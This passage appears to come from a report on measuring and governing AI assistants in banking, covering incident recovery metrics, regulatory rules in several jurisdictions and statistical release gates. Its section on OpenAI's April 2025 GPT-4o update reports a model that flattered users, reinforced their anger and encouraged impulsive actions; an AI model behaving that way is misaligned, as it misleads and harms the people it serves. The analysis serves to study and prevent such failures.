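The starting point matters just as much. Apache DevLake's *DORA*, a guide to a software dashboard, gives the example of a change that goes live at 10:00, causes an incident at 10:20 and is fixed by 11:00. The dashboard starts the clock when the change goes live, so the recovery time is 60 minutes instead of the 40 counted from the incident. At the bank, starting the clock at detection would remove 53 of the 54 hours before the fix.

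### Recovery within a conversation

An assistant can also correct itself before a conversation ends. The bank can measure how long this takes in turns, by counting the messages the customer sends between the error and the correct answer.

Suppose reviewers find 100 conversations in which the assistant's first answer was wrong. The assistant gives the right answer after one more turn in 40 of them, after two in 15 and after three in 5. The other 40 end without the right answer. The 60 recoveries took an average of 1.4 turns, but that figure leaves out the 40 customers who never got the right answer. A better summary is that 40% of the conversations recovered within one turn and 60% within three.

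Time to recovery depends on how often customers question a wrong answer as well as on the assistant's ability to correct it. Testers can measure that ability separately by replying "Are you sure?" to answers they know are wrong. They should also challenge correct answers, because an assistant that always backs down would recover quickly from its mistakes but also abandon correct advice.

A service's time to recovery shouldn't end when the assistant corrects itself for one customer, because the next customer may still get the same wrong answer.

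### Mean and median

Most incidents end quickly, but a few last much longer. If six incidents last 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 96 hours, the mean is 18 hours, though none of them lasted close to that long. The median, 2.5 hours, is closer to a typical incident, but it would still be 2.5 hours if the longest incident had lasted five hours or five months.

If the bank cut the longest incident from 96 hours to 48, the mean would fall to 10 hours and the median wouldn't change. The geometric mean (the sixth root of the product of the six durations) is about 4 hours for the original list. A single long incident affects it less than it affects the ordinary mean. With only six incidents, though, the bank can list them all and explain the 96-hour one, which may have caused most of the harm.

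### Unfinished and undetected incidents

If the 96-hour incident is still open when the bank writes its report, leaving it out would cut the mean to 2.4 hours and the median to 2. The figures would improve because the worst problem was unsolved. If the bank includes the incident at its current length, the final mean will be at least 18 hours, and the median will stay at 2.5 hours however long the incident lasts.

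Open incidents are harder to count when some began only recently. Suppose the bank has ten incidents and wants to know what share it resolves within seven days. It resolved two on day 2 and two on day 5, four have been open for more than a week, and two began three days ago and are still open. Counting the two recent incidents as failures gives 40%, and leaving them out gives 50%.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, counts each incident for as long as the bank has observed it. On day 2, eight of ten incidents (80%) remained open. By day 5, the two recent incidents had dropped out of the calculation, and four of the remaining six stayed open. The estimated share still open after seven days is 80% × 4/6, or 53%, so the bank resolves about 47% in that time.

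No method can include a fault that nobody noticed, so better detection can make the figures worse. Suppose the bank has the same six faults in each of two years: five two-hour outages and a wrong answer about pension transfers. In the first year, nobody notices the wrong answer, and the mean recovery time is two hours. In the second, a weekly review of sampled answers finds it after ten days and the bank fixes it immediately. The mean rises to about 42 hours, although fewer customers get the wrong answer.

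A manager whose bonus depended on the mean would have a reason to cancel the review. To reduce this incentive, the bank should report detection time separately from repair time and record whether staff, software or customers found each fault.

### The dispute over mean time to recovery

Software engineers have long used mean time to recovery (MTTR) to judge how well they handle outages. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report by Davidovič, used simulations and statistical analysis to show that MTTR is poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

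The simulation compares two groups of incidents after shortening every incident in one group by 10%. A useful average should show the improvement. Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* describes the same test with data from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which holds more than 10,000 public incident reports from about 600 organisations. For most of the companies tested, the difference in means varied widely around 10%, and sometimes the shortened incidents appeared to have taken longer. The results were more reliable for one company with thousands of incidents, but still sometimes wrong.

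The skewed durations explain much of this. According to InfoQ, 53% of incidents in the 2021 VOID report ended within two hours, while a few lasted much longer. Nash adds that the durations are unreliable because people have to decide when an incident started and stopped. MTTR came from factories, where similar machines break in similar ways and repair times are predictable.

In *Measuring Incident Duration* (undated), jabenninghoff argues for keeping durations but agrees that the ordinary mean is misleading. The analysis simulates incidents with a median of 70 minutes and uses the geometric mean to compare two groups of equal size.

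| True reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years of data to detect a 10% improvement reliably, but only two years to detect a 50% one. By the same model, a bank with a dozen incidents a year would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a 50% improvement from one year to the next.

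Comparisons across many companies can use much larger samples, which is jabenninghoff's main reason for keeping such measures. One long-running source of these comparisons is DORA, a research programme on software teams that has no connection to the EU law with the same initials. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, lists its five current measures:

- **Change lead time:** the time from finishing a piece of code to putting it into service.
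- **Deployment frequency:** how often a team puts changes into service.
- **Failed deployment recovery time:** the time to recover from a change that went wrong.
- **Change fail rate:** the share of changes that cause a failure.
- **Deployment rework rate:** the share of changes that are unplanned fixes.

Failed deployment recovery time replaced MTTR in 2023 because MTTR mixed failures caused by a team's own changes with those caused by external events, such as a data centre outage. The new measure would include the bank's faulty mortgage prompt, but it might exclude a fault caused by an outdated document, because the bank hadn't changed anything. A bank that adopts this measure therefore needs to record the excluded faults separately.

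Other engineers have looked for replacements. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck warn that MTTR creates perverse incentives, but argue that engineers have to offer managers an alternative. Nash suggests recording how many people and teams worked on an incident, and studying near misses. In a case study of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes timing the stages of an incident separately and using percentiles for sparse or skewed data.

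Timing the stages separately seems most useful for a bank, because slow detection and slow correction need different remedies. A yearly average would add little with so few incidents, so the bank should also set a time limit for each one, such as correcting the error for every affected customer within 14 days, and explain any breach.

### Why assistants are harder to repair

When an assistant gives a wrong answer, technical monitors detect nothing because it still returns normal text at normal speed. The bank has to find the fault by reviewing answers, or wait for an employee or customer to notice. By contrast, a website that is down returns error messages, which software can detect within seconds.

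Once the bank detects the fault, it has to find the cause, which may be the model, the prompt, the index or a change the supplier made without notice. The bank can replay failed questions while changing one component at a time, but only if it recorded which versions produced each answer. Restoring last week's prompt won't help if the index contains the wrong document, as in the fee-change example.

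Sometimes a bank can't return to the earlier version of a model, because the supplier has withdrawn it or has updated the model without changing its name. The bank then has to contain the fault by other means, such as sending mortgage questions to staff, until it has tested a replacement. It should practise this hand-off in advance, because one that works for 100 customers a day may fail for 2,000.

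Confirming the fix also takes longer for an assistant than for a website. One successful visit is good evidence that a website is working again, but an assistant may give the right answer once and the wrong one the next time. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 300 independent answers without a fault to show, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below 1%. If the bank records the system as fixed when it restores the old prompt, it should separately record when this check ends.

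### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT is not a regulated financial or medical service, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough detail to reconstruct most of the recovery timeline. In a post with the same title, published the same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared it to a good account of an outage.

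| Point | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fault begins | The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April |
| Fault detected | By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring |
| Harm contained | Late on Sunday, a change to the system prompt reduced much of the effect |
| System fixed | A return to the old version began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours |
| Affected users identified | OpenAI describes no such step |
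| Users corrected | OpenAI describes no such step |

OpenAI could report a recovery time of one day for the rollback, about two days from detection to the fix, or about five days from the start of the rollout. Even the five-day figure excludes the tests before the release, when a small group of users tried the new model.

The detection time is also debatable. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because its automated tests generally looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy. If the testers' comments count as detection, OpenAI detected the fault before most users saw it.

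The prompt change shows why containment should be timed separately. It reduced the problem within hours, while OpenAI rolled the model back more slowly to keep the service stable. OpenAI also restored the old model before it fully understood the cause. On 2 May, its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

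OpenAI could restore an old version of the model and change the system prompt. A bank that uses a supplier's model may be able to change only the prompt, and may not know that the model has changed. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced this update proactively, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes didn't have enough detail.

Correcting users would have been difficult in this case. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The bank can tell a customer the right repayment charge, but there is no equivalent correction for someone a model encouraged to make an impulsive decision.

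### Reporting deadlines in the EU

Legal deadlines for reporting an incident are counted from when a firm becomes aware of it or classifies it, and the firm meets them by filing a report. A firm can therefore meet every deadline while its customers still have the wrong information.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for assessing people's creditworthiness. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers major technology incidents at banks, insurers and other financial firms. The table takes the AI Act limits from Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, which reproduces the text, and the resilience act limits from the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2025/301, as originally adopted.

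| Law | Report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Most serious incidents | 15 days after awareness |
| AI Act | A death | 10 days after awareness |
| AI Act | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |
| Resilience act | First notice | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness |
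| Resilience act | Intermediate report | 72 hours after the first notice |
| Resilience act | Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report |

The AI Act's time limits for reporting are maximums. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

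Article 73 became applicable on 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*), but its practical effect is doubtful for now. The amendments that took effect on 27 July, contained in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the deadlines but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will generally cover systems already in service on those dates only if their design later changes significantly.

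Even then, most wrong answers from a bank's assistant would fall outside Article 73. An assistant that only explains fees would not normally be high-risk, and an incident is serious only if it leads to one of the harms the Act lists. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance on this definition (European Commission, 2025) treats a significant drop in accuracy as a possible malfunction, but a malfunction without a listed harm is not a serious incident.

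For listed high-risk uses, Article 73 also limits the reporting duty to breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights if the provider already has equivalent reporting obligations under other EU laws. This limit could apply to a bank that builds its own credit-assessment system, if its duties under the resilience act count as equivalent.

A bank that buys a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A delay could leave the provider less time to report, because the 15-day limit can start when the bank becomes aware of the incident.

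Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This doesn't appear to prohibit an emergency rollback, but the provider should first save the faulty model or its version number, the prompt, the index and the logs. The bank should do the same for faults it doesn't have to report, since it needs the logs to find the affected customers.

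The resilience act may not cover a wrong answer either. Under the act, an event is a technology incident only if it compromises the security of the firm's systems. An outage caused by an attack clearly qualifies, but a badly worded prompt that leads the assistant to give customers the wrong repayment charge may not, even if it costs them more than the outage would.

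## What supervisors require of testing and monitoring

Incident rules apply after an assistant has failed, but supervisors also expect firms to test and monitor AI systems beforehand. The main rules in banking, medicine and EU AI law do not name any of the six metrics or set a maximum error rate for an assistant, so the firm usually chooses both the metric and the pass mark. The rules differ mainly in whether anyone outside the firm checks that choice.

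### American banks

In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, summarises the new guidance, which covers how banks develop, validate and monitor their models. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions such as making a payment. It therefore covers a bank's statistical credit-scoring model but not an assistant that explains the score to customers.

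The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, and they expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. An article in American Banker (2026) criticised the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many AI questions themselves.

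The OCC filled part of this gap in November with a framework for its own examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", but the term includes ordinary customer-service assistants. The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure increase. A simple program that can start transactions may need tighter control than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

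The OCC's framework describes four illustrative risk tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier and that messages to customers initiated by an AI agent are in the second. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the framework has no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier. A bank and its examiner could therefore agree on an assistant's tier but disagree about how many mistakes it may make.

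The section on performance monitoring also lets the bank set its own thresholds. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), metrics and thresholds "may be calibrated" to the system's consequences, autonomy, variability and rate of change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which is another reason for the fictional bank to sample mortgage-deadline answers separately.

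Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that, under the framework, one-off testing may also be inadequate for systems whose outputs vary, or whose behaviour changes when someone updates the model or the prompt. A bank that measured its assistant's unsupported-claim rate only before launch would therefore have weak evidence about the version in service a year later.

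The framework is most specific about wrong information. Legal 500 quotes its warning about outputs that are "materially inaccurate, misleading, or inconsistent with product terms", and says it singles out hallucinations about fees, rates, account status and policies. Of the six metrics, the unsupported-claim rate comes closest to measuring this, if the evidence set contains the product terms. The share of contradicted claims would be more relevant than the share with no evidence, because a claim can be missing from the terms without being inconsistent with them. The bank would also need its superseded-source rate to catch answers based on old terms.

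The share of seeded errors that reviewers miss and the time to recovery could also help show that the bank's controls work. Examiners may consider whether the people overseeing an assistant have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank can show this with the share of missed errors, but not with the accept-without-edit rate. After a failure, banks may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the corrections are complete. If the time to recovery is measured only until the bank restores the old prompt, it covers none of those steps.

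This is guidance for examiners, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The binding duties come from existing law, including the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. The ban protects an individual customer who was told the wrong fee, so a low average error rate may be a weak defence.

The framework also covers only institutions the OCC supervises, which are national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) suggests that state-chartered banks and credit unions may find the framework useful, but the framework isn't addressed to their examiners. These institutions may still face similar questions. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were both discussing AI in every routine examination, mostly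 to find out what banks were doing. Neither had required specific practices, according to the report.

### The Treasury and NIST frameworks

In February 2026, the US Treasury released an AI risk framework for financial institutions, adapted from NIST's general framework (Watson, *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, October 2026). The NIST framework is voluntary. It calls for organisations to select metrics for their most significant risks but doesn't prescribe how much risk they should tolerate.

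NIST also began work in April on a critical infrastructure version of its framework, and until 6 October it took comments on a draft framework for testing and validating AI systems. The testing framework could be more useful for the six metrics than another list of principles. If NIST settled how to count claims and which ones to include in the denominator, two banks could at least report the same quantity, even if they set different pass marks.

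### The FCA's Consumer Duty

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, said in 2025 that it planned no new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. The most relevant is the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Unlike the American guidance, the Duty is binding, and it applies whether an employee or an AI assistant answers the customer.

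Firms must monitor the outcomes their customers get and, where appropriate, test their communications before using them. They must also avoid putting unreasonable barriers in the way of customers who need support. The FCA lets each firm decide which data would show that it meets these requirements.

The fictional bank's metrics would supply only part of that evidence, because most of them describe the assistant's text, while the Duty concerns what happens to customers. Suppose the bank reports that 2% of claims about early repayment were unsupported. The FCA would have more reason to ask how many customers repaid their mortgages because of those claims, what they were charged and whether the bank refunded them. To find out, the bank would have to link its log of the assistant's answers to its account records.

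Control discoverability fits the Duty better, since it measures whether customers can get help. The Duty also requires firms to look for groups of customers who get worse outcomes than others. The fictional bank would therefore have to pay attention to the gap between its older and younger testers.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Boards and senior managers should set a clear risk appetite, meaning how much risk the firm is willing to accept. Firms should also apply controls, including testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management, in proportion to the risk.

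The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) can consider a firm's compliance with its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk, although the guidelines are not law and ignoring them is not an offence. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027. The expectations on controls over the life of a system, including testing and monitoring, start on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

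Some uses need very little testing or monitoring. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm. Its examples include drafting and proofreading emails. This may not cover every drafting assistant, because a wrong deadline in a reply to a complaint could cost a customer money.

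A firm remains accountable for a chatbot it buys from a supplier. If it can't bring the risk within its appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. That expectation is hard to apply unless the firm has expressed its risk appetite as numerical limits. A board can judge whether an unsupported-claim rate of 3% in answers about fees is too high if it has set a limit of 2%, but not if it has only stated a "low appetite for customer harm".

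Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* (2026) describes two resources that are more practical but are not rules: a toolkit with case studies from financial institutions, which MAS released in March, and a handbook on generative AI guardrails from a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore.

### AI medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to reviewing a pass mark in advance. With some exceptions, it regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before significantly changing such a device, which would be slow for a model that needs frequent updates.

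Since 2022, the law has allowed a maker to have a "predetermined change control plan" authorised in advance. FDA guidance for AI devices recommends that the plan contain three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with criteria that the new version has to meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

If the new version meets the criteria, the maker can release it without another application. If it fails, the plan doesn't authorise its release.

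Although the FDA's guidance is not binding, the maker must follow the authorised plan. A maker that departs from the plan may need a new authorisation before selling the changed device. The maker proposes the thresholds, which differ between devices, and the FDA reviews them before the maker knows how a future version will perform. This makes it harder for the maker to set a threshold to suit the new version's results.

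For a medical assistant, such a plan could include limits on the unsupported-claim rate and on false certainty, with separate limits for high-risk advice. Source freshness would matter if the planned change were a new edition of a clinical guideline.

Many hospital assistants fall outside these rules. Software for scheduling or billing is not a medical device. Nor is some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if it meets four conditions:

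- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

This exemption covers only software for professionals, so an assistant that gives treatment advice directly to patients doesn't qualify. One that drafts replies for a clinician might qualify, depending on what the maker intends it to do and what it shows the clinician.

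The last condition concerns whether a clinician can check the recommendation. Clinicians who can check it may still miss errors, and the physicians in the message simulation missed most of them. The FDA reviews no threshold for an exempt assistant, so a hospital that buys one has good reason to measure how often its own clinicians miss errors. It could also measure how often the passage shown beside a claim fully supports it, since a clinician who reads only that passage can't verify a claim that goes beyond it.

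### High-risk assistants under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most detailed binding rules on testing, but they cover only high-risk systems. They have been postponed and will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The table applies the Act's list to some typical assistants.

| Assistant | Normally high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Tells bank customers about fees | No |
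| Assesses a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Assesses risk or sets prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Answers questions about a home insurance policy | No |
| Triages emergency patients | Yes |
| Helps a judge to research and apply the law | Yes |
| Helps a law firm to research a case | No |

The category depends on the intended purpose, so the same language model can be in both. If the bank started using its fee assistant to decide who could afford a loan, the assistant would become high-risk. Because the bank had changed the purpose, it could also become the assistant's legal "provider", the role that carries most of the duties.

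Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't specify values. The rule is close to a legal requirement for a release gate, and it bars the provider from choosing the thresholds after seeing the results.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics it used in the instructions for use, so a bank that buys a credit-assessment assistant will at least see the supplier's figure. For an assistant that writes text, one of these metrics could be the rate of unsupported claims. But a supplier that declared "98% accuracy" without explaining its labels and denominator would tell the bank very little. The Act also directs the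 European Commission to encourage common benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, which could eventually reduce this problem.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. The firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

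Awareness is a weak test, because the first trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that even physicians trained in AI reason worse when the AI's suggestions are wrong. A firm could document a training course under Article 14 and still not know how many errors its reviewers miss. Planting errors for reviewers to find would provide much better evidence, and a practical exercise could show whether staff can find the stop control in time.

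Providers and users of high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking their main duties. Banks and insurers that follow the internal governance requirements in financial services law count as meeting the Act's duty to monitor the high-risk systems they use. Their evidence may therefore go to the financial supervisor, in whatever form it accepts.

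### Leaving the pass mark to the firm

| Rules | Who chooses the pass mark | Who outside the firm sees it |
|---|---|---|
| OCC framework | The bank | An examiner, if they ask |
| FCA Consumer Duty | The firm | The FCA, if it asks |
| MAS guidelines | The firm | MAS, if it asks |
| FDA change plan | The maker proposes it | The FDA, before it authorises the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Buyers see the declared accuracy, and authorities can request the test records |

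Financial firms tend to favour this freedom. ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, told MAS during its consultation that oversight should depend on context, use and impact. MAS said respondents strongly supported a principles-based approach proportionate to risk.

A single legal limit on an AI assistant's error rate would probably be too strict for some questions or too loose for others. An error rate that is tolerable for answers about branch opening hours would be unacceptable for answers about mortgage deadlines. Firms could also easily meet a fixed limit on one metric in harmful ways, such as by making the assistant decline difficult questions or hedge every answer.

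When banks choose their own definition of an error, nobody can compare their results. Two banks could each report that their assistants passed a 2% error limit, even if one counted only contradicted claims and the other counted every claim that wasn't fully supported. Their supervisor couldn't tell which assistant was safer, and a bank with a poor assistant could pass by choosing the easier definition.

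A supervisor could fix much of this without setting a pass mark. It could require firms to report each rate using standard labels and a standard denominator, along with the share of questions answered, while letting them choose their own limits for each type of question. The figures still wouldn't be fully comparable, because one bank's customers may ask harder questions than another's. But the supervisor could see when a firm had set an unusually lenient limit and ask why.

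Approving each limit in advance, as the FDA does, would give supervisors a stronger check, but it would require far more staff because a bank may change its assistant's prompt every week. Advance approval seems practical only for the few uses where one wrong answer can do serious harm.

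## Turning metrics into release gates

Most supervisors let a firm choose its own pass mark. To apply it, the firm needs a release gate, a condition set in advance that a version must meet to be released or to stay in service.

### Setting up a gate

Suppose the fictional bank has a new version of its assistant and is most worried about its mortgage answers, because a customer who follows wrong advice about repaying a loan can lose thousands of pounds.

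| Step | The bank's choice |
|---|---|
| Choose the harm | A customer loses money because of wrong mortgage information |
| Define the event | A critical error: an answer with a wrong mortgage charge, rate or deadline |
| Set the tolerable rate | Below 1% of mortgage answers |
| Fix the sample and decision rule | 500 past questions from different customers; the one-sided 95% upper bound must be below 1% |
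| Name who decides | The heads of mortgages, the assistant team and risk, any of whom can refuse |
| Run the test | Reviewers label answers without knowing which version wrote them |
| Release in stages | 5% of conversations, then 25%, then all |
| Set rollback conditions | A list of events that send customers back to the old version |

The order matters because a team that started with its existing metric would probably limit the unsupported-claim rate across all answers. Only 200 of the bank's 10,000 weekly answers concern mortgage deadlines, so even if all 200 were wrong, the overall share of faulty answers would rise by at most two percentage points.

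A limit of 1% means accepting up to two wrong mortgage deadlines a week. Someone at the bank has to agree to that number, and the error rates of the current version and of human staff are useful comparisons. For an assistant that drafts text, the limit also depends on how many errors reviewers miss. Ali and colleagues estimate the error rate after review as the error rate in drafts multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers miss 40% of errors and the bank tolerates errors in 1% of letters, up to 2.5% of drafts can contain errors.

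Ali and colleagues recommend that the business owner, the model owner and the risk function agree on thresholds before anyone sees the results. Their system, EnterpriseVal, gives each metric two thresholds. The outer threshold is the minimum standard for any use, and the inner one is the standard for expanding use without extra controls. In the credit-memo pilot, the thresholds for the hallucination rate were 10% and 5%. The decision depends on the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, so the bank rejects the system if the upper bound is 12%, allows conditional use with extra review if it is 7%, and can expand use if it is 4%.

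Writing down the thresholds in advance exposed a mistake in the pilot. The outer limit for irrelevant content was 50%, but the inner limit, which was meant to be stricter, was 55%. The pilot also showed why a gate needs an interval. Gemini 2.5 found 80% of the credit-policy items it should have found, but the inner threshold required more than 80%, so the model received only conditional approval. Ali and colleagues say the right response was to grade more items. The pilot recorded no intervals, so its results illustrate the rule but don't establish that either model passed.

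Any change to an assistant is a reason to measure it again, but a bank that edits its prompt every week can't have people read 500 answers each time. It needs a shorter test for small edits and a written list of changes that require the full test. It should be cautious about which edits it calls small, since a GPT-4o update that OpenAI expected to be subtle had larger effects.

### An absolute limit

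Suppose reviewers find one critical error in 400 answers. The observed rate is 0.25%, well below the bank's limit, but the sample may have been lucky. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the true rate p at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. With one error in n answers, p is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With one error in 400 answers, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.2%, so the version fails. With one error in 500 answers, the bound is about 0.95%, so the version passes.

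| Critical errors found | Smallest sample that passes a 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

If reviewers notice only 80% of critical errors, the bound for one error in 500 rises to about 1.2% and the version fails.

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a study of a small model whose output has to pass an external check, fixed its sample and a rule of this kind in advance. If there were no errors, the rule required at least 59 released outputs for the main tier and 29 for a lower one. These samples are just large enough to bring the upper bound on the error rate below 5% and 10%, respectively.

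The rule protects customers but also rejects many good versions. With 500 answers, a version whose true critical-error rate is 1% has a 4% chance of passing, but a version with a rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 29% chance. The bank would need about 1,900 answers to give that version an 80% chance. If it can't test that many, it should accept that it will often reject good versions, rather than relax the rule when a version narrowly fails.

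### No worse than the current version

The second rule allows the new version to be worse than the current one by at most a fixed margin. It is useful when nobody can say what absolute rate is tolerable, or when the test questions are harder than real ones.

Comparing only the observed pass rates of two versions is a common mistake. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a simple rule that approved a new version if its observed pass rate was no more than three percentage points below the old one's. With 20 to 200 test cases, the rule approved between 29% and 42% of versions that were actually worse. A gate that accounted for uncertainty could not make up for the small samples. It still approved between 22% and 35% of the worse versions, and it held back 24% to 49% of versions that hadn't changed at all.

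Small margins require very large samples. Suppose 2% of claims are unsupported in both versions, and the bank wants to show that the new one is less than half a percentage point worse. It would need about 9,700 independent claims from each version for an 80% chance of showing this. With a margin of one percentage point, it would need about 2,400.

Even with enough data, quality can decline through a series of releases. If the release gate allows each version to be up to half a point worse than the last, five releases that are each 0.4 points worse will all pass, and the unsupported-claim rate will rise from 2% to 4%. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", since it can also happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the previous one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated approval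 policies for medical software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules. Policies that limited errors over the whole series of approvals controlled it and still approved most of the beneficial changes.

One simple rule compares each new version with the original instead of the current one. This makes a long decline less likely, but it lets a product that has improved a lot fall back to where it started. The bank can compare each new version with the current one and also apply a fixed absolute limit. Feng and colleagues also require a new version to be better on at least one measure, which blocks changes that carry risk for no benefit.

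### A veto on any critical error

A veto on any critical error is easy to explain and may reassure a board, but when it is applied to a random sample, a team can improve its odds of passing by testing fewer answers. If the true critical-error rate is 0.1%, a sample of 400 answers has a 67% chance of containing no critical error, while a sample of 2,000 has only a 14% chance. The veto can also let through a worse version, since one with a rate of 0.5% has a 13% chance of passing on 400 answers.

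A veto works better when it is based on a fixed list of questions with known answers, especially ones that earlier versions got wrong. The bank should ask each question several times. If the new version gives a wrong repayment charge one time in five, asking once will miss the fault 80% of the time, while asking ten times will miss it 11% of the time.

The bank could sensibly use all three rules. It would apply the veto to known critical questions, the absolute limit to a random sample of mortgage answers, and the comparison with the current version to measures such as the share of questions answered.

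EnterpriseVal requires a version to pass on every metric, so that an excellent score on one can't offset a dangerous score on another. In the credit-memo pilot, a weighted average put Llama 4 ahead when all the metrics counted equally, and Gemini 2.5 ahead when accuracy counted for more. But requiring a pass on every metric causes more rejections. If a good version has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 53% chance of passing them all. Ali and colleagues therefore advise firms to set gates only for metrics that correspond to a serious harm.

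Some gates have a middle outcome for near misses. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), engineers decide whether to release a version that narrowly misses a threshold, and a version that falls far below it (for example, under 70% of the target) is rejected automatically. The bank should record who approved each near miss and why, or the middle outcome will become the usual way to pass. The bank should also check that its quality scores affect the verdict, because they didn't in the food-ordering agent's gate.

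### Testing until a version passes

Repeated testing can let a bad version through a release gate even when each test is sound. Suppose a version's true critical-error rate is exactly 1%, which gives it a 4% chance of passing one test of 500 answers. If the team makes only cosmetic changes after each failure and retests with new questions, the version has a 33% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

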